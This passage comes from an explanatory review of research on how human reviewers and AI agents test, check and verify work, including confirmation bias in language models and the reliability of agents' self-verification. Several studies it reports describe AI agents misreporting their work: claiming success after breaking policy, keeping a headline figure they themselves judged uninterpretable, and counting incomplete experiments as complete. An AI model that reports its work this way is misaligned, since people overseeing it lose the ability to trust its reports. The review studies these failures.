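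Warning reviewers about mistakes may not be enough. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight data analyses by a language model. The flaws were the model's own, and the researchers had identified at least one in each analysis. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the best three reviewers earned a bonus. No flaw was found by all ten reviewers, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. For example, the model was asked for the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Reviewers were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. The agent's report on the import is also missing a step, since it includes no test of a genuine order.

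Incorrect AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis task in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals to below its starting level.

There is less evidence from real work. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, identified 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects, and found that the projects had accepted many flawed ones. Their data do not show whether reviewers missed the flaws or knowingly accepted them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports no sign that doctors in a clinical trial had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. But doctors who don't copy a chatbot's assessments may still miss its mistakes.

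### When the AI explains its work

An explanation might help a reviewer find an error, or just make the work seem more convincing. Kaufman and Murali showed each programmer some assertions with a comment describing them in ordinary English and some without. Overall, the comments did not improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Accuracy was lowest when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, with 54.3 per cent of judgements correct, compared with 62.7 per cent when there was no comment, although the researchers treat this difference as anecdotal. Incomplete comments significantly reduced accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised confidence to 4.25 out of five, from 3.99 with no comment. The agent's report resembles an incomplete comment if it correctly states that the import "drops duplicates" but leaves out what else the import drops.

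*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the task alone. By that standard, a list of the 200 dropped rows would help the shop's reviewer more than a paragraph about how the new code works. Virk and Liu had some success with a clearer layout. When they divided the analyses into separate steps, eight of nine reviewers noticed that the model had tried only one price. Only four of nine noticed when the layout also listed alternatives to each step, though the alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks. These groups are too small to show which format is better.

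Prompts for critical thinking can also work less well than hoped. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts for people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. People given prompts about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" prompts missed the most.

Less is known about the effect of an AI's apparent confidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language could plausibly increase automation bias, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. Rabbi and colleagues found that the quality of an agent's written summary had little effect on whether a project accepted its change, in contrast to earlier findings about human contributors. This is some reason to doubt that good writing alone wins approval.

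### Weaker tests or easier approval?

A reviewer who approves faulty work may have run no severe test, or may have run one and explained away the failure. None of these experiments shows which is more common when people review AI work, and approval rates alone may not reveal it. Suppose, as before, that 80 per cent of wrong imports pass a test with a duplicate and 20 per cent pass a test with a returning customer's new order. One reviewer tries only the duplicate and approves whatever passes, so she approves 80 per cent of wrong imports. Another tries only the new order but blames the test for three in every four failures. He approves the 20 per cent that pass and three quarters of the 80 per cent that fail, so his approval rate is also 80 per cent, even though he needs to take failures more seriously and she needs a better test.

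Their false alarm rates would differ slightly. If correct imports fail either test 5 per cent of the time, she will reject 5 per cent of them and he will reject just over 1 per cent. An experiment would need hundreds of reviews to detect that difference reliably.

The nearest evidence comes from ten more programmers who talked aloud while judging assertions for Kaufman and Murali. In 29 of their 50 judgements, they thought the assertion was wrong, and in 18 of those they worked through a case it would get wrong. In 14 of those 18, they did so to confirm a doubt they already had. They only occasionally tried to break an assertion that seemed right. If reviewers generally behave this way, they will rarely test plausible but wrong work severely. But ten people are too few to establish that, and they reviewed no human-written assertions for comparison.

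*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which roughly mean doubting an AI's output, checking it and using it. Several of the studies it reviews measured only reliance. That measure alone would not show that the developer who pasted in the styling code had doubted it and had not checked it.

Researchers could study this further by giving reviewers a runnable program with planted faults, randomly labeled as the work of either an AI agent or a colleague. They would record every input reviewers tried and how they interpreted each result. They could then calculate the share of planted faults that each reviewer's tests could expose, whether or not the reviewer approved the program. If the AI label reduced that share, reviewers would be running weaker tests. If the share stayed the same but reviewers approved more programs after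 seeing a test fail, they would be applying a lower standard for approval to the same evidence.

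## How language models choose tests and use the results

The reviewer that approves an agent's import may be another language model. Researchers can study a model's tests more easily than a person's, because they can log every test it runs and everything it writes about the result. This lets them study separately whether models choose tests that could contradict their hypotheses and whether they revise a hypothesis when a test contradicts it. Most of the evidence comes from number puzzles and from agents that do scientific research, and much of it concerns models older than today's strongest.

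### Wason's game with language models

In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues had language models play a version of Wason's number game. Each game began with three whole numbers that fitted a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the rule in one sentence and then proposed a triple, and a program answered whether it fitted the rule. Unlike Wason's students, the models were never told whether a guess was right. A model succeeded if any of its guesses matched the hidden rule, even if it later switched to a wrong one.

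The 16 hidden rules were split into four groups of four, and each group had five starting triples. Each model played every rule with each of its group's triples, which made 80 games. Every starting triple fitted all four rules in its group. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime numbers", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "non-increasing", meaning that no number is larger than the one before it. The model had to find out which of the four rules applied, without knowing that there were four.

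The researchers classified each test by having a second model turn the stated guess into a short program, which they ran on the next triple. They called the test compatible if the triple fitted the guess and incompatible if it didn't. Klayman and Ha call these positive and negative tests. One of the researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The stated guess may not always have been the idea the model was testing, though. When the researchers made one model guess again from the same point in a game, the new guess agreed with the old one about 82 per cent of the time.

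The researchers tested eight models in eleven settings. In six settings the model used a thinking mode, writing out its reasoning before answering, and in five it answered immediately. They tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family both ways. Without any special instruction, success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking to 73 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every setting, compatible tests outnumbered incompatible ones, which made up 12 to 42 per cent of the total. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's strongest models may do better.

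### More thinking, fewer incompatible tests

Models tended to have more success in settings with a larger share of incompatible tests. Jhaveri and colleagues take this as a sign that less confirmation bias would help models find the rule. But strong models may both test more widely and reason better, and results from the three Qwen3 models that played with and without reasoning suggest that reasoning matters a great deal.

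| Model | Thinking mode | Games solved on the first guess, of 80 | Games solved after testing, of 80 | Share of tests that were incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 1 | 4 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 7 | 10 | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 14 | 4 | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 10 | 17 | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 18 | 8 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 12 | 21 | 12% |

With thinking on, all three models solved more games, although the share of incompatible tests fell by half or more. Qwen3-14B ran about 19 incompatible tests per failed game without thinking and about seven with it, but the number of games in which its tests led it to the rule rose from four to 17.

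OpenAI's GPT-4o, which played without a thinking step, is a more extreme case. It solved nine games, all on the first guess, before it had tested anything. In each of the other 71 games, it ran 45 tests, about nine of them incompatible, and never found the rule. A few more incompatible tests would probably not have helped, because it made so little use of the answers it already had.

### Did the hidden rules favour negative tests?

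Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection to Wason's design, but they also use mostly broad hidden rules, so their game rewards incompatible tests, as Wason's did.

However, the rules were more varied than "broad" suggests. Among whole numbers from −99 to 100, the rule "at least one odd" covers seven triples in eight, while "all cube numbers" covers fewer than one in 10,000. Which kind of test can refute a guess depends on how the hidden rule relates to that guess. Suppose a model is given 97, 67, 37 and guesses "all prime numbers". If the hidden rule is "non-increasing", the compatible test 5, 17, 19 refutes the guess, because its numbers are all prime but increase. If the hidden rule is "all positive" or "contains a prime", any three primes will fit it, and only an incompatible test such as 8, 7, 4 can refute the guess.

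In this example, a model that tries 5, 17, 19 runs a better test than one that tries 89, 67, 13, which is another falling set of primes and fits all four rules. But both tests count as compatible, and so both count towards confirmation bias. The count does not separate better tests from worse ones, which is also a weakness of the counts of software testers' tests.

### Two instructions from experiments on people

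Jhaveri and colleagues next tried two instructions that had helped people. Dual-Goal is the DAX and MED version of the game, in which the model had to state a rule for each name. Think-in-Opposites follows the training that Branchini and colleagues gave their participants. The model had to pick a feature of the example, build a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it fitted the rule. For example, the numbers in 97, 67, 37 fall, so the model might try three that rise. If the rising triple also fits, the order probably doesn't matter.

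The table gives the average success rate in each group of settings, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Settings | No special instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

The paper's abstract reports an average rise from 42 to 56 per cent. This matches the average across the six thinking settings and both instructions. Averaged the same way across all eleven settings, the rise is from 32 to 39 per cent.

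Think-in-Opposites raised success in ten of the eleven settings and made no difference for the smallest Qwen3 model without thinking. Dual-Goal helped every thinking model but lowered success in three of the five settings without thinking. Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33 per cent to 10, and it solved those 10 per cent on the first guess. Having to state two rules may have been too much for a model that could not reason first. The models also had less help than Gale and Ball's students, who saw an example of MED as well as one of DAX before they began.

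It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better tests. The Think-in-Opposites prompt ended with advice to test triples that contradict the current idea as well as triples that confirm it, and this advice might have worked without any mention of opposites. The thinking models also reasoned at greater length. In the five thinking settings where text length was measured, they wrote an average of 17 per cent more per turn with Think-in-Opposites and 38 per cent more with Dual-Goal. The score of one thinking model, QwQ-32B, rose from 50 to 59 per cent with Think-in-Opposites, although its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests hardly changed.

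In a smaller experiment with a similar result, the researchers gave three Qwen3 thinking models a list of candidate rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. The success rate stayed at 79 per cent for one and rose from 77 to 79 per cent for the other. The researchers think the list made the game too easy for the choice of tests to matter much. They may be right, but the clearest change in how models tested still brought almost no gain.

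### Training models to test differently

Because users will sometimes forget to give a special instruction, Jhaveri and colleagues tried to build the habit into the models. They had a model play with the Think-in-Opposites instruction, collected 72,000 of its test turns, and trained the same model to produce those turns under the ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B rose from 41 to 64 per cent, about the same as with the instruction. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 per cent, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

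Qwen3-8B did much better, reaching 59 per cent, when it learned from tests that the larger model had chosen under the Think-in-Opposites instruction. Some of this gain came from imitating a stronger model. Qwen3-8B reached 44 per cent when it learned from tests that the larger model had chosen without the instruction, although its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests did not change significantly.

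The researchers then tried the trained models on a different puzzle, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. A machine switches on when the right objects are on it, and the player must work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or, in a version the researchers added, exactly one. Training only on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's score from 57 to 77 per cent. Without training, it scored 86 per cent when given a version of Think-in-Opposites written for this puzzle. Qwen3-8B showed no clear benefit from training on its own tests, scoring 32 per cent before and 34 per cent after.

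In mathematics, only the smaller model clearly improved. The researchers gave each model competition problems, told it when an answer was wrong, and let it try again up to five times. On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent with the training and 33 per cent without it. Qwen3-32B rose from 73 to 80 per cent, which could easily be chance. So each model transferred the habit to one new task, but not clearly to the other.

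The mathematics result is also weak evidence about checking, because the experimenters told the models that their answers were wrong. Training may have made Qwen3-8B more likely to abandon a failed solution, but an agent that has just repaired an import must first find out whether the repair worked. Jhaveri and colleagues leave debugging and tool use to future research.

### Results that research agents ignore

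In the number game, a program answers every test with yes or no. Agents in real work have to decide what a result means for their claim, and they can ignore it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in agents that do scientific work. In more than 25,000 runs across eight fields, the agents did tasks such as simulating molecules, planning chemical syntheses, and identifying unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind today's strongest.

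The researchers analysed how the agents reasoned in a sample of these runs. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in each trace (the written record of a run) as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates of belief or commitments to an answer. The model then linked the steps that depended on one another, and the researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

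In 68 per cent of traces, the agent gathered a result and then ignored it. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tried to test. It changed a belief because evidence had refuted it in only 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7 per cent. The shop's agent would show the first pattern if 200 dropped rows appeared in its log and it never mentioned the number in its reasoning.

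These figures are shares of traces, so an agent that used 30 results and ignored one would still count among the 68 per cent. Some results may also need no response. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82 per cent of traces, on routine tasks with a fixed procedure, which were also the tasks they did best. On tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses, they ignored evidence in 60 per cent of traces. That share is still high, and it matters more because missing a result on these tasks can lead to a wrong answer.

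The 26 per cent figure has a similar problem because it covers all the labelled traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. It therefore doesn't mean that agents ignore three refutations in four. Someone would have to count the refutations to find out how often agents ignore them.

The results are also less certain because a model did the labelling. The bad patterns consist mostly of missing steps or links, so overlooking a link between a result and a later decision makes the agent look worse than it was. An automatic check confirmed that every label had a supporting quotation in the trace, but this catches invented labels, not missed ones. On a set of 25 traces, people agreed with the model 95.7 per cent of the time and with one another 92.6 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but the set is small, and an expert had revised the labelling instructions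 until the labels matched the expert's own reading. The labels also cover only what agents wrote down, so they may miss changes of view that agents did not state.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested two kinds of scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and runs its commands) and found that the choice of scaffold made little difference to success. They conclude that the problem is in the models and that better scaffolds alone will not fix it.

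Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that changes at least what agents record. Their agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, had to enter each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it was true, and could change that probability only by attaching evidence. An agent could declare a hypothesis supported at 80 per cent or more and refuted at 20 per cent or less. In three runs without the register, the agents spent 83 per cent of their labelled steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. In three runs with it, they updated beliefs regularly, which is to be expected because the software gave them a place to do so.

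Agents that kept more careful records did not necessarily test their hypotheses harder. Across three research tasks, the agents never overturned a hypothesis that they had initially given a probability above 70 per cent. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agents may have been confident only when they had good reason, or may have tested their favourite ideas too gently. Researchers can't tell from the register which explanation is right. Hypotheses that agents made by merging earlier ones started at 81 per cent on average, already above the threshold for support. Researchers could learn more by planting plausible but false hypotheses at a high starting probability and counting how many the agents reject. GPT-5.5 is newer than the models in the larger study, but like them it is no longer among the strongest.

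### When the evidence changes and the answer doesn't

Researchers can change the evidence and see whether an agent's answer changes, instead of interpreting its written reasoning. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions about data on gene activity in single cells. They ran each agent on the original data, on data with the evidence for the right answer removed, and on data edited to support a different answer. To confirm that each edit had worked, they calculated a statistic chosen in advance. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of the cells, changed answers no more often than running the same agent twice.

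In one run, the agent had to say which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line the blood vessels. The usual answer, which a standard benchmark would accept as correct, is PECAM1, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left".

The main results come from three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest available. The models were right 95 per cent of the time on the original data, and 83 per cent of the time when given the question and some background but no data. When the data were edited to support a different answer, they gave the new answer in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original one in 30 per cent. Zhang and Li counted only 41 per cent of answers as grounded in the evidence. To count, the agent had to be right on the original data, give the new answer on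 the edited data, and, when the evidence was missing, either change its answer or say that the data were insufficient.

Newer and stronger models were not better at following the reversed data. Opus 5.5 was right 98 per cent of the time on the original data and followed the reversed data in 59 per cent of runs. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 87 per cent of the time and followed the reversed data in 72 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly and followed the reversed data in 65 per cent of runs. With so few models, this may be chance, or models with more knowledge may have less need to look at the data.

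The result with missing evidence is the weaker part of this case because the questions were multiple choice, so an agent that had to pick an answer could reasonably rely on what it already knew. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on the original data did not change.

Keeping an answer when the data contradict it can also be reasonable, as in McKenzie's example of someone who hears that the Earth is a cone. PECAM1 is a well-known marker, and a biologist whose data pointed to another gene might suspect a mislabelled file. But a biologist would be expected to mention the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned it. The agents were also only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions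 of two cell types, which they followed 67 per cent of the time.

To test whether the agents could read the data, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code in ten of the tasks. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed data in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58. They could already do the analysis, so prior knowledge is the most likely reason they had followed reversed data less often when they saw the real names. The codes also removed other clues in the names, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason.

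This is close to confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense, since an existing belief led the agents to discount the evidence they saw. But the belief came from training, not from their own work. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would hold as firmly to a claim that its own repair works.

### A result its author called uninterpretable

An agent can also understand a result and still leave its claim unchanged. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the energy load of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. The agent downloaded real data, kept the later measurements for testing, and trained both models. The simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower than the network's, and the agent opened the abstract of its report with this figure.

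The network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in the load, while the agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60 per cent. Almost any working model would have beaten it, so beating it was almost no evidence that the simple model was good (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). In its report, the agent reviewed its own work and wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable".

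The agent could have retrained the network, or used one line of code to compare the simple model with a forecast that just repeats the last measurement. It did neither, and it left the 22.4 per cent figure in the abstract. It in effect withdrew that claim a few pages later, but someone who read only the abstract would have believed it.

Better tests would not have prevented the error in this report, because the agent already had the evidence against its claim and had interpreted it correctly. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it noted in its log that 200 dropped rows seemed too many and then reported that the import drops only duplicates.

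Fei and colleagues examined 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks. They report that in 82.5 per cent of runs the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. An AI judge produced this figure after reading the code, logs and reports. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the exact percentage is doubtful because the researchers have not published the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure and are less confident about the group that includes this one. The failure was among the ten most common for at least seven of the eight combinations. The strongest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 has since replaced Opus 4.8, and these runs cannot show whether it behaves differently.

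Fei and colleagues suggest that when an agent describes its main result as uninterpretable in its own review, software could refuse to accept the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They did not test this. It would work only if the agent had found the flaw and written it down, and it could lead agents to write milder reviews to get their reports accepted.

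## How reliably agents verify their own finished work

Agents usually check their own work before declaring a task done, a step known as self-verification. To measure how well these checks work, researchers must know whether the work was correct when the agent checked it, because the agent may change it afterwards.

### Replaying the first solution

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliably ten agents verified their own finished work. The agents worked by typing commands into a terminal. Each ran on a different model, but all used the same simple software. Each agent attempted each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. Every task has an official test, but the agents did not see the results.

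Three language models read the log of each run and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution, meaning one it could have submitted, right or wrong. They also labelled whether the agent then checked this solution and whether the output of the first round of checks showed an error. The researchers settled most disagreements by majority vote. They then replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the task and ran the official test, so that they could compare the agent's check with the official result for the same solution.

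In one run, the agent had to complete a computer-readable proof that n + m = m + n. Its first complete solution filled both gaps in the proof, but the replayed file failed the official test. Without knowing this, the agent ran a proof-checking program, which rejected line 13. It corrected the line, ran the program again, and stopped when the proof passed. Luo and colleagues would count this as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

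The replay worked in 98 per cent of attempted runs. The labels are less certain because the three judging models agreed with human-reviewed labels only 77 to 87 per cent of the time, and that comparison covered just 20 runs.

### What a pass from the agent is worth

The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53 per cent of the runs that produced one, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. So they rarely forgot to check. But the checks showed an error in only 61.43 per cent of wrong solutions. Right solutions passed 90.25 per cent of the time. About 32 per cent of first solutions were right, so 1,000 of them would divide roughly like this:

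| First solution | Check shows an error | Check shows no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 | 288 | 319 |
| Wrong | 418 | 263 | 681 |
| Total | 449 | 551 | 1,000 |

Of the 551 solutions that pass, 288 (52 per cent) are right, and of the 449 that fail, 418 (93 per cent) are wrong. Luo and colleagues directly measured similar averages of 51.52 and 92.65 per cent.

Right solutions pass 90.25 per cent of the time and wrong ones 38.57 per cent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That makes it stronger evidence than the shop owner's test with a duplicate (1.19) but weaker than the test with a returning customer's new order (4.75). An error signal is about 6 times as likely when the solution is wrong as when it is right (61.43 per cent against 9.75 per cent). If all a reader knows is that about 32 per cent of first solutions are right, a pass raises the probability that a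 solution is right to 52 per cent, and an error lowers it to 7 per cent.

This arithmetic is approximate because it leaves out the few checks that gave no usable result and combines averages across ten models that differ a great deal. The next table shows five of those models.

| Model | First solutions right | Wrong solutions in which the check showed an error | Passed solutions that were right | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
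|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 2.1 |

A solution that passes GPT-5.5's check of its own work is more than twice as likely to be right as one that passes Qwen3.5-9B's, because GPT-5.5 gets more solutions right in the first place. A pass from GPT-5.5 is itself weaker evidence that the solution is right than a pass from Qwen3.5-9B. But GPT-5.5 may not be worse at checking. A strong model probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, such as a program that won't start, so its remaining mistakes are harder to find. To compare how well the models check, researchers would have to give them all the same wrong solutions.

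### Repairs

Agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors that their checks were judged to have detected. The judging models had to count an error as detected if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent overlooked the contradiction. Some of the unrepaired errors may therefore be ones the agent never noticed, like the results that research agents gathered and ignored.

The same rule helps explain the other 39 per cent of wrong solutions. Almost none of the checks agents ran on them produced output that showed the error, so the problem was the choice of checks rather than how the agents read the results.

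Checking still helped a great deal, with accuracy rising by 25.4 percentage points, from 31.93 per cent for first solutions to 57.34 per cent for final ones. Repairs of errors detected in the first round of checks account for about 18 or 19 of those points, calculated by multiplying out each model's figures. The labels covered only that round, so much of the rest probably came from fixing errors that agents found later.

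Models that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). A strong correlation is expected, because each repaired solution raises final accuracy and a better model will do well on both measures.

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on 500 software repairs and found a weaker link between checking and success. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on tests and other checks tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.50), but one agent solved 78 per cent while hardly checking. Better models may simply check more, so the correlation doesn't show that running more checks would improve a given agent's results.

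Training experiments give better evidence that agents can learn to check and repair their work. Luo and colleagues had smaller models produce a first solution, then had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, take over the session to check and repair that solution. They trained the smaller models on GLM-5.2's part of the successful sessions. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 46 to 63 per cent, compared with 55 per cent when it was trained on sessions in which GLM-5.2 had done the whole task. Across three models, first solutions also improved, but a little over half of the average gain came from what the models did after the first solution.

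### What agents do when someone tells them they are wrong

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten agents, including newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of real Python projects. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation, worked on the code as it stood after the previous request, and submitted when it believed it had finished. They then ran hidden tests on the submission but never showed the agent the results.

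The agents tended to submit once their own tests passed, but Cuadron and Gupta report that these tests barely lowered the chance that the hidden ones would fail. On average, agents left all the code working at the end of 51 per cent of chains, and got through 39 per cent without failing a request or breaking earlier work. A low error rate is enough to cause results like these, because an agent that gets 95 per cent of requests right will get 20 in a row right only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Requests that started from broken code also failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

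In another version, the agent received a message after each failed request saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the work. Agents completed 59 per cent of chains with these messages. Depending on the model, they repaired between 28 and 60 per cent of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with between 8 and 30 per cent without the message. A fresh start without the message did not help. The agents could therefore repair some of the errors they had failed to detect on their own.

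A shop owner has no hidden tests that return a message like "verification failed". But she may notice that a customer's order is missing and tell the agent, which gives it more information than that message would.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

A test can catch a misunderstanding only if its writer did not share it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls the result of a shared misunderstanding a common-mode failure, an engineering term for parts that fail together from the same cause. Suppose the shop's agent takes "duplicate" to mean any further row from the same customer. It writes code that drops those rows, then imports a returning customer's new order and checks that the order disappears. This row could expose the mistake, but the agent expects the wrong result, so the faulty import passes.

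Mehtiyev and Assunção describe 12 software bugs that needed only small changes but that all 19 agents failed to fix. The best agents' repairs ran and passed the agents' own tests, then failed the official ones. In one case, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution on certain screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again every time someone saved and reopened the figure. The agent tried to prevent the doubling in the display code. The official three-line repair instead restored the original value before saving. An agent that thinks the fault is in the display will naturally test the display. Official tests can also be wrong or too strict, though, so some of the 12 failures may be due more to the tests than to the agents.

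*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much worse a model's tests become when it has just written faulty code. Five models solved short programming problems, and the researchers kept one wrong solution per problem, choosing ones with faults that were hard to expose. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one. The models' tests caught about 14 per cent of the faults when written in the same conversation and about 25 per cent when written in a new one.

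The researchers also had the model read the code, write tests and then look for mistakes in its own tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests this way, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Coverage did not explain the difference, since both sets ran about 97 per cent of the lines of code.

Tests written from the description caught the faulty behaviour more often than tests written by models that had seen the code, even though they often reached it less frequently. The models that had seen the code seem to have run the right cases but recorded the wrong answers as correct. Konstantinou and colleagues prefer this explanation, though they did not directly measure whether the answers were correct. If they are right, telling a model to try more unusual cases will not be enough, because it also needs a source other than the code for the right answer.

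Other studies of tests written by language models reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from faulty code, only 2.98 per cent of the tests failed on that code and passed on the repaired version. This figure cannot be compared with the 14 per cent because it counts tests, not faults, and a good set of tests may contain many that are unrelated to a particular fault. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was only weakly related to fault detection when models had worked from faulty code. An agent's report that its tests cover 97 per cent of the program is therefore poor evidence that they would find a mistake.

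Many tests written by language models are also wrong. *REAgent* (2026), which proposes a method for repairing reported software faults, found that only 12.97 per cent of the tests models wrote without special guidance reproduced the reported fault and then passed once the official repair was in place. The method raised this to between 23 and 46 per cent. The paper also reports that even imperfect tests improved the repairs, which fits the gains that Luo and colleagues found.

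Agents also check their work by printing values. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes prints from assertions. If the shop's agent only prints "200 rows dropped", the code raises no error, so the agent must notice that 200 is too many.

### Can a second model break the link?

A second check adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two checkers each miss 39 per cent of wrong solutions and their misses are independent, only 15 per cent (0.39²) will get past both. If they always miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family nearly always miss the same errors, especially when the reviewer has only the code to go by, but this is a hypothesis, not a measured result.

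*Who Verifies the Builder?* similarly argues that a second agent in a separate session may adopt the first agent's misreading if it reads that agent's code, explanation or tests. Even if it reads none of these, a second agent that runs on the same model has had the same training. The paper leaves it to experiment to determine how much separate sessions help and whether a different model is also necessary.

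Shared mistakes may become less common as models improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared twelve models on competitive programming problems and found that stronger models' failures were less correlated. But the study compared solutions by different models, so its finding may not apply to an agent that tests its own code, since that agent writes the code and the tests from the same interpretation of the task.

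### Forgotten cases and code that merely runs

An agent can understand a task correctly and still leave part of it out of both the work and the check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes an example from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, planned to test four mathematical methods at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments from the first. The second program reported 41 of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent relied on this count in later reviews, when it should have compared the results with its original plan.

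Lee and colleagues use the term "lenient self-verification" for when an agent treats a narrow check as proof of a broader claim, or accepts a result despite contrary evidence. They read the logs of 64 submissions and found it in 58. However, the agents worked for hours on each paper, and a single lapse was enough for a submission to count. None of the submissions met every requirement the scientists had set, so the study doesn't measure how often agents check leniently when their work is right.

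Agents may also assume that they have completed a task because their code runs. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 run a fictional company through real business software. In one task, the agent was allowed to order only from American vendors. The software stored each vendor's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the vendor's name. In another, the rules required an employee's holiday to be on consecutive days, but the agent split it up and claimed that it had succeeded.

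Neither mistake produced an error message. Ivanov and colleagues point out that such software gives immediate feedback on a misspelt field name but usually none when an agent breaks company policy. An agent that keeps working until the errors stop will therefore tend to stop too early. Ivanov and colleagues say that the agents "almost always reported success", but give no count. The study used only 20 scenarios and two models that are now well behind the best, so it shows how this mistake happens better than how often.

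### Mistakes, gaming and false reports

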